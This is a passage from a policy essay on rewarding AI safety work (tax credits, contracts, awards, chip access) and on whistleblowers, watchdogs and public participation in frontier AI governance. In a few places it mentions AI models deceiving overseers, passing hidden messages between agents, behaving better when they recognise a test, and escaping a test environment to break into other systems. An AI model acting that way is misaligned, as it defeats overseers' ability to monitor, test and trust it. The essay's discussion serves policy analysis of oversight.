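Arbel bases the proposal on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The National Academies list the Act's three main rewards: public funding for clinical trials, a tax credit for 50 per cent of the cost of clinical testing, and an exclusive right to sell the drug for seven years. Regulators have since approved hundreds of these drugs.

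Arbel notes that the drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks a safety credit could do the same at a company like OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 or 2 per cent.

The evidence on the Act is more mixed than the number of approvals suggests. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a significant and lasting rise in new trials for the more common rare diseases but a much smaller effect for the rarest. A tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase demand for the result, so it has the least effect where demand is low.

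AI safety research probably divides in a similar way. Customers will pay for coding agents that don't delete their files, so a credit should produce more of that work. Research into whether a very capable system could deceive its overseers has much less commercial value, so a credit may do least for the research that companies neglect most. Even where a credit raises spending, it may not improve safety much. The Schaeffer Center's *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?*, a review of the evidence, concludes that research tax incentives raise spending but have much more limited effects on innovation.

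The tax credit may not have been the Act's strongest reward. Congress halved it to 25 per cent in 2017, and BioCentury's *Not so bad* reports that drug developers and policy scholars expected little harm because more powerful incentives remained. One was the exclusive right to sell a drug. Giving one AI developer exclusive use of a good safety method would defeat the purpose, since the public wants every developer to use it. Arbel suggests letting the inventor patent the method but requiring the inventor to license it to rivals at a modest royalty. That could work for a tool that developers buy, but it would be harder to enforce for a training method, because outsiders can rarely see how a developer trains its models.

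Tax credits can also cost far more than legislators expect, because the cost depends on how much companies spend. Shortly before the orphan drug credit was cut, the US Treasury expected its yearly cost to rise from $2.3 billion in 2017 to $15.3 billion in 2027, according to BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017).

### Credits for customers

Arbel would also reward people who buy safety-certified AI services, perhaps with a tax credit worth 10 per cent of the price. The precedent is the credit for energy-efficient products. He writes that Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their goods to qualify for it, so the United States influenced foreign factories without a treaty.

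This reward would be large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Suppose all customers of the invented developer with $2 billion in monthly revenue could claim the credit. If the developer lost its certificate, it would have to cut its prices by a tenth to keep its customers' costs the same. It would then give up $200 million a month, as much as it gained by releasing a model a month early.

The public would pay up to $2.4 billion a year for this one developer, mostly to subsidise purchases that customers would have made anyway. The credit would also encourage people to use more AI, including any certified model with a danger that the certifier had missed. It would have no effect on open-weight models that people download free, because the credit is 10 per cent of the purchase price.

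### Public contracts and guaranteed purchases

Governments can reward safety with money they already spend. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how the US military, with a yearly budget of $916 billion, uses its purchasing rules to change its suppliers' products. For example, it has a three-level cybersecurity standard for contractors and checks that they comply. Similarly, Arbel proposes giving AI developers with good safety records priority for contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research.

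Public contracts alone are a modest reward for the largest developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A contract worth $100 million a year would add about 0.4 per cent to the income of a company with $24 billion in annual revenue. The indirect value may be greater, since approval for classified work can reassure customers such as banks and hospitals.

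A guaranteed purchase suits an invention that doesn't exist yet. In July 2020, under Operation Warp Speed, the US government ordered 100 million doses of Pfizer's coronavirus vaccine before the main trial had begun, and promised to pay only if regulators authorised it. A government could promise $500 million for a tool that detects AI agents passing hidden messages to one another, provided every developer may use it. The inventor would then earn something from its rivals' use of the tool, and the public would pay nothing for failed research.

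The difficulty is writing a specification that a bad tool can't meet. Engineers could probably write one for hardware that protects a model's weights from theft, but not yet for a method that supposedly stops a model from ever deceiving anyone, because they have no dependable way to test whether it works.

### When the government wants fewer restrictions

A government can also use its purchasing power to make a developer drop limits the developer has set on the use of its models. Anthropic's terms barred the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses.

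The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

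After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The company therefore stood to lose far more than a $200 million agreement.

The department had relied on two different laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. It rejected one of the designations but said the department could still choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s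 supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

So the department could still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them. The effects may spread further, since lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

The department had a serious argument that an elected government, not its supplier, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. Anthropic replied partly on safety grounds, telling the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Whoever was right, a developer that depended heavily on public contracts would find it harder to keep such a restriction on how its model is used. Congress could limit this danger by writing the safety conditions for contracts into law, so that an official couldn't reverse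 them during a negotiation.

### Awards and rankings

Awards cost little, and AI researchers already compete for status. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He also proposes a public ranking of who solves recognised safety problems first. The figures he cites from two precedents are weak evidence for awards. He cites a quality award whose benefits were about 820 times its costs, and a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about half their industries' average.

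The ratio of 820 to 1 comes from Link and Scott's *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program* (2011). The programme publishes criteria for good management and gives the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award to the organisations that best meet them. Link and Scott surveyed 273 applicants, and 45 replied. They asked how much each organisation would have had to spend to become as well managed without the criteria. They also asked how much less the organisation would then have earned, and how much less its customers would have gained.

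These were guesses about a hypothetical, and small differences in them had large effects. A company with $1 billion in sales that ticked "5%-10%" for its lost earnings would add $50 million to $100 million to the first year's benefits. The 45 replies gave a ratio of 351 to 1, and scaling them up to all 273 applicants gave 820 to 1. The ratio was 3 to 1 when the benefits included only the money that applicants saved by not developing their own criteria.

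Self-selection makes the larger figures even less reliable. Organisations that expected the most from the programme were the most likely to apply, and those that benefited most were probably the most likely to answer the survey. Scaling up assumes that the 228 organisations that did not answer gained just as much for their size. The survey also asked about the criteria, not the prize, so even accurate answers would show little about the value of prestige. NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts* still gives 820 to 1 as the ratio for the whole US economy.

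The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs* reports that in 2019 the injury rate at members' fixed sites outside construction was 51 per cent below their industries' average. This doesn't show that membership reduces injuries, because a workplace needs a below-average rate to join.

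*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that OSHA had never compared the programme's members with similar workplaces outside it. It also found that 12 per cent of members had an injury rate above their industry's average, and that some workplaces stayed in the programme after fatal accidents. In about a third of the cases the auditors could check, the injury rate a workplace reported differed from the one OSHA found on its visit.

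These workplaces kept their status with poor or inaccurate records, although Arbel thinks prestige is hard to fake. An AI ranking could have the same problem. A ranking based on reported incidents would favour developers that hide incidents, and one based on test scores would favour models that behave better when they recognise a test. A medal for a published safety tool is a safer idea, because other researchers can check whether the tool works.

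### Investors, lenders and chips

Frontier developers need outside money to build data centres, so investors and lenders could demand an audit before providing it. Brundage includes such checks among his alternatives to fines. Tomei and colleagues explain the incentive with a formula for what an uncertain investment is worth to an investor:

value = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

*E*(*X*) is the average return the investor expects, *σ*(*X*) is how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. A developer that discloses its risks in a standard form may reduce that uncertainty and so raise money on better terms.

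However, *E*(*X*) normally includes only the investor's own gains and losses. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion accident, an investor with $10 billion in the developer stands to lose only $10 million on average, a hundredth of the world's expected loss. The investor's dislike of uncertainty adds to that figure, but it would have to be extreme to raise it to the world's expected loss. Investors may also profit from the speed that makes an accident more likely. Tomei and colleagues' own example is BP, whose shares lost 55 per cent of their value after its 2010 oil spill. Investors pressed the company to disclose its risks, but only after the spill.

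Controlling access to advanced chips would give a government far more leverage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only developers that accept oversight should be able to assemble the vast numbers of chips needed for frontier training. They would have to notify the government before a large training run, and later they might also have to submit risk assessments and let auditors see how they use their data centres. Similarly, countries could be allowed to import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. Such a rule is unusually practical for chips because many of the steps in making them can be carried out by only one to three companies in the world.

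Making developers earn access to chips would be more like licensing than a reward, because they can now buy chips without meeting any such condition. They would probably resist the scheme as strongly as they resist licensing. Developers also already own many chips. Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme becomes much weaker if better methods let companies train frontier models with far less computing power. And if the government gave careful developers extra chips as a prize, those developers might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which is the main source of risk in Gan's model.

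### What the public would be paying for

The rewards differ greatly in size, and the larger ones generally require somebody to make a harder judgement. For the invented developer with $24 billion in yearly revenue:

| Reward | Most it could be worth in a year | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent credit on $120 million of research | $30 million | Whether the work counts as safety research |
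| A contract like Anthropic's | $100 million | Whether the developer meets the contract's safety conditions |
| 10 per cent credit for customers | $2.4 billion | Whether the model is safe enough to certify |
| Access to advanced chips | Much of the company's future revenue | Whether the developer is following the rules |

A tax credit for customers needs a standard for what counts as a safe model, and no such standard exists. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. That is reasonable for protection against known attacks, but a certificate based on a weak standard could make a dangerous model cheaper than a safer one without a certificate. The research credit avoids this problem because a tax official can determine that a project studies deception without judging whether any model is honest.

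The research credit is more vulnerable to relabelling. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. One of the eight areas that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists is "effective human-AI interaction", which could describe much of the work of improving a chatbot. A developer that passed off $1 billion of ordinary research as safety work would collect $250 million. It could do this without changing its research or how it spends the subsidy, so the risk remains even if, as Arbel thinks, it would be irrational to divert small subsidies into capability research that companies already have good reason to fund. The duty to publish is a better defence, because a developer won't want to show rivals its commercial methods to claim a quarter of their cost, but it fails if the company can remove whatever it likes on security grounds.

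Some people will object to paying rich companies not to endanger others. Such payments may also encourage companies to create the hazards they are paid to remove. In the 2000s, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced extra gas to earn more of them. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Similarly, an AI developer rewarded for every dangerous flaw it fixed could profit from building models with more flaws.

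Paying for published research carries much less of this risk and is like funding a university laboratory, because everyone can use the results. Guarding a model's weights and testing it before release are ordinary costs of running a dangerous business, and the public has no more reason to pay for them than to pay for a chemical plant's leak prevention. A credit could exclude these costs, but the proposed list doesn't clearly do so. It covers the "development" of protections against unauthorised access, and a developer could describe much of its routine security work that way.

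## Employees, civil society and the public

Most proposals for governing frontier AI depend on officials or verifiers who would deal with the same few developers year after year and could come to share their point of view. One remedy is to involve people who have no reason to stay friendly with the developers. Employees, campaign groups and ordinary citizens could all play this role, but they have very different amounts of information and power.

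### A third party at the table

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help the company capture the regulator. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to choose cooperation over prosecution if they regulated few companies, dealt with one industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many inspectors from the industry. A frontier AI regulator would probably fit all four descriptions. Rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion make both capture and useful cooperation harder.

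Ayres and Braithwaite's alternative, which they call tripartism, gives a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. The group could therefore take the company to court if the regulator ignored a violation.

They use a simple model to show why this makes capture more expensive. Suppose a company must spend *L* on lobbying to win over the regulator, and the same amount on each of *N* groups that could sue. Capture then costs

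(*N* + 1) × *L*.

If *L* is $10 million and capture is worth $15 million to the company, adding one group makes capture unprofitable. But if capture let a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $200 million, as in the earlier example, it would take 20 groups. Ayres and Braithwaite think the model understates the protection groups provide, because some campaigners can't be bought and even one of them is enough to prevent capture.

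Tripartism works only if the public interest group has money and technical help, because a right to sue is worth little to people who can't afford lawyers or experts. The group's members must also be able to learn what their leaders agreed to and replace those leaders, and rival groups must be able to compete for its place. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple version, with one group taking part, for enforcing existing rules, and they think writing new rules would need wider participation.

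Ayres and Braithwaite want the group's leaders to face competition because the group could itself be captured. Making it representative is harder in AI than in their simplest example, a workplace, where workers can elect a safety representative who faces the same dangers they do. There is no such election for everyone an engineered pandemic might kill. Many AI policy groups depend on donors and have no voting members who could remove a leader for making a bad deal.

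A group can also be too hostile to compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study of 34 American states in which workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers filed more complaints, though they note that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also argue that groups are often combative because they have been shut out. In their model, a group that can't tell whether a company is cooperating does best to assume it isn't.

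Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical", and others doubt that it would work in practice. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law review article, concludes that such collaboration can succeed only where the issues are local and the groups are willing to cooperate. Frontier AI is not a local issue, so the full scheme probably would not suit it. The three rights are still useful for judging weaker arrangements, and few outsiders in AI have even one of them.

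### Employees who report dangers

Employees have information that campaign groups lack, but they can lose a lot by using it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this case and argues that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers employees feared were not yet illegal.

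The laws and bills differ most on that point:

| Law or bill | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | All employees for violations of law; only staff responsible for critical safety incidents for other dangers | Violations of law; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the attorney general or federal authorities |
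| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members, plus relatives who could suffer retaliation at work | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Senate bill) | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | The company or the government |
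| Amendment to the US defence bill | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the Senate bill | The company or the government |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had realised in advance that a model might escape from its test environment and break into another company's systems. SB 53 would have protected the engineer only if they had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, such as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, unless OpenAI was also breaking a law. The EU directive would have helped only if the danger involved a breach of EU law. The Senate bill would have protected the engineer best, because it covers a "substantial and specific" danger even if the danger is neither illegal nor catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues note that American law has used this standard for government employees for decades.

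The bill's prospects are poor. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. He and Senator Chris Coons offered the similar amendment to the defence bill in June 2026 because Congress passes a defence bill every year. AI bills have moved slowly in the House too. Eleven cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

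LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law lets any employee report that a large developer has misled the public about its safety framework or failed to follow it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update whoever made the report every month on the response, and inform the board every quarter. However, if only a few people may use the channel, the company can probably guess who made a report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

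Retaliation is often hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 helps workers in such cases by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is a much greater threat to a large developer. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for unclear remedies and a lack of compensatory and punitive damages, which could make lawsuits a weak deterrent too.

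### How SB 53 became narrower

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as all employees. The San Francisco Public Press found in a December 2025 investigation that, between 2 and 5 September, legislators limited the protection for reporting catastrophic risks to employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. This excluded many people who could be the first to notice a danger, such as the contractors that frontier developers often hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

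The public can't easily learn who asked for the change. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told the newspaper he could not recall the details, and the state senate released letters to its committees but no direct communications with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had warned about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. He defended the compromise, arguing that protecting too many people could lead some to use the law unfairly.

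Gandhi's concern justifies limits on where employees may take confidential information, but it is a poor reason to exclude whole groups of workers. A contractor who reports privately to the attorney general exposes no more secrets than an employee who does the same. The newspaper also found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover a wider range of safety hazards.

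SB 53 can protect employees before any harm has occurred, contrary to what the newspaper suggests. As LawAI points out, a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists. The threshold could still discourage reporting, because it's very hard to know in advance whether a fault could kill 40 people or 60. It also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents.

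*More on SB 53*, a critical blog post, objects that California already had significant protections for whistleblowers. The state's general law does protect people who report lawbreaking, but it doesn't protect people who report dangers that break no law, and those dangers are a large part of what worries AI safety researchers.

### Paying people to report

Protection at best leaves whistleblowers no worse off, but a reward can make up for a damaged career. Under a 2010 law, the SEC, the US securities regulator, pays people 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person.

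There is reasonable evidence that rewarding whistleblowers works. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they could often share in money recovered for the government, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) found in a closer comparison that the SEC programme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, relative to companies already subject to similar state laws.

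Brundage thinks the same approach could work for frontier AI safety. But it would need larger penalties than California's. A whistleblower who received 10 to 30 per cent of SB 53's maximum $1 million fine would get $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked. The EU's maximum fine for the invented developer with $24 billion in revenue would be $720 million, and the same share of that would be $72 million to $216 million.

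Employees who are rewarded with a share of the penalty get nothing for reporting a danger if the developer has broken no law. Legislators could require developers to report serious dangers, which would make hiding one an offence. They could also pay fixed awards from a public fund when the regulator confirms that a warning revealed a serious danger, whether or not anyone had broken the law. This would encourage employees to speak up early, while a share of the penalty may encourage them to wait for the violation to grow. The regulator would need experts who could tell a good warning from a mistaken one, and it should pay only for information it didn't already have.

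Whistleblowers also need confidentiality. The SEC lets people report anonymously through a lawyer, but LawAI notes that SB 53 guarantees neither anonymity nor confidentiality to employees who report to the attorney general.

### Writing Europe's code of practice

Civil society groups can help write rules, monitor companies, complain to regulators and sue. One unusually large rule-writing effort produced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.

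The AI Act gives developers a stronger role than civil society in drawing up a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office may invite developers "to participate", while civil society and independent experts "may support the process". In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had their own workshops with the experts who were leading the drafting. They said most other participants had little chance to speak in the large meetings and could mainly vote for questions online.

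The drafts also changed in ways that campaign groups opposed. Early versions would have required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider, and the final code names only four risks that all of these developers must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Organisations representing authors, publishers and musicians complained that their comments on copyright were largely ignored in the final text.

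Companies complained as well. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers could threaten to refuse, and campaign groups had no comparable threat. This probably gave developers more influence than the workshops did, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers reject it.

It is difficult to tell whose comments changed the text. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, found a similar problem in four urban planning projects that used AI. Records seldom linked people's contributions to any resulting changes, so participants couldn't tell whether they had been heard. Publishing the reason for accepting or rejecting each major proposal would be an easy improvement.

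American groups have mainly tried to influence legislators. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. They didn't ask for a place in negotiations with developers or a right to sue, the two powers that would let them act when a regulator would not.

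### What happens when a watchdog complains

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated this coding model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against models with that rating deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

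OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed this model could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company also called its framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed.

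The Midas Project did useful work using only published documents, but it couldn't see OpenAI's test results or get a ruling on what the framework meant. Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. A right to sue would have let the group ask a judge to decide, and every developer would have learned from the ruling how precisely it must follow its own promises.

Members of the public can complain to regulators but can't make them act. California's SB 53 lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model a specific right to complain to the Commission about the model's developer. It also lets independent scientific advisers issue formal alerts. Campaign groups have no equivalent right to complain about these developers, though approved consumer organisations can bring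 some collective lawsuits under the Act.

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 offers a stronger model. It lets citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Any fine goes to the Treasury, so the citizens don't profit. A similar rule for AI would leave the regulator in charge but give it a deadline to act before citizens could sue.

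Federal courts would limit suits by outside groups, because a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Someone who stops swimming in a polluted river can meet that requirement, but a developer that skips a safety test may not yet have injured a specific person. California's courts have looser rules on who may sue, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have been able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The state's attorney general is using that law against OpenAI. A legislature could let outside groups sue in state court over clear duties, such as publishing a framework or hiring an auditor, and leave judgements about catastrophic risk to the regulator.

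### Asking the public directly

Campaign groups may not share the public's views, and several governments and companies have instead asked ordinary people. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a roughly representative group of people by lottery, give them information and time to debate, and ask for their recommendations.

Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU Council. Among other things, they wanted people to keep control of AI and wanted the public to learn more about it. The government received their report but had no duty to follow it.

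Taiwan's exercise had clearer results. In March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. They supported verifying advertisers' identities and making platforms share liability for victims' losses. Parliament passed a law with similar provisions that July. It was not required to, but the government had asked a narrow question about a problem it already wanted to solve.

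Companies can consult the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic alone decided which suggestions to use. It trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

None of these groups could delay or stop a model. Mushkani proposes giving community representatives "capability vouchers", which would let them restrict or pause particular functions of an AI system where an organisation had agreed to this. That might work for a city's planning software, but a frontier developer would be unlikely to agree to it. A more realistic step would be to require the regulator to answer an assembly's recommendations publicly by a set date and explain any it rejected.

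### Money, secrecy and legal pressure

Campaign groups have much less money than the companies they watch. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into a political group that sought to weaken New York's AI law. Campaign groups' funding can also create conflicts of interest. The Public Press reports that some safety organisations receive money directly from AI firms. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, gets much of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Relying on a few donors makes its grantees less independent, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

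Experts are also scarce. *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 report on California's law by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists where its contributors now work. One writer has since joined Anthropic, two joined Coefficient Giving, and another joined the state office that receives reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, an adviser to the report who earlier proposed voluntary private verifiers, is now at OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but they also mean that critics may be considering future jobs at the companies they criticise.

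Legal pressure can discourage critics even when a company doesn't sue them. In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or other rivals were funding them. That was a legitimate question, but some demands went much further. Encode's general counsel said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53. Answering a broad subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a group with few staff can't easily spare.

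Individuals are even more exposed. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, told senators that a potential whistleblower is "you and you alone" against a company with lawyers. Legal aid for whistleblowers and small nonprofits would help, as would letting judges order a company to pay the costs of an unreasonable subpoena.

### The case against more participants

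Wider participation can slow decisions. The European code was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, though pressure from companies and governments may also have contributed. In an emergency, a regulator shouldn't have to negotiate with a public-interest group before stopping a dangerous model. The group could review the decision afterwards, which would still discourage officials from doing favours for developers. Ayres and Braithwaite reject mass participation in every decision and prefer a single group, partly because it causes less delay.

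A stronger objection is that a group that could see everything the regulator sees might learn how to bypass a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, and a spy or careless employee could leak what it learned. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a compromise in which developers would give vetted experts from universities and civil society information on risks, near misses and safeguards, but would give details of how they build their models only to the government. The experts would also need excellent security.

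This compromise weakens one of the protections against capture. If experts can't tell their members what they saw, the members can't judge how well the experts represented them. Publishing the experts' general conclusions and any disagreement with the regulator, without the dangerous details, would restore some accountability. Involving more than one group would also make a bad deal harder to hide.

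Lack of expertise matters more for some decisions than others. Randomly chosen citizens can't judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was good enough. But experts have no special authority to decide whether an earlier release is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Regulators could ask a citizens' assembly what level of risk the public would accept, and leave specialists to judge whether a model stays within it.
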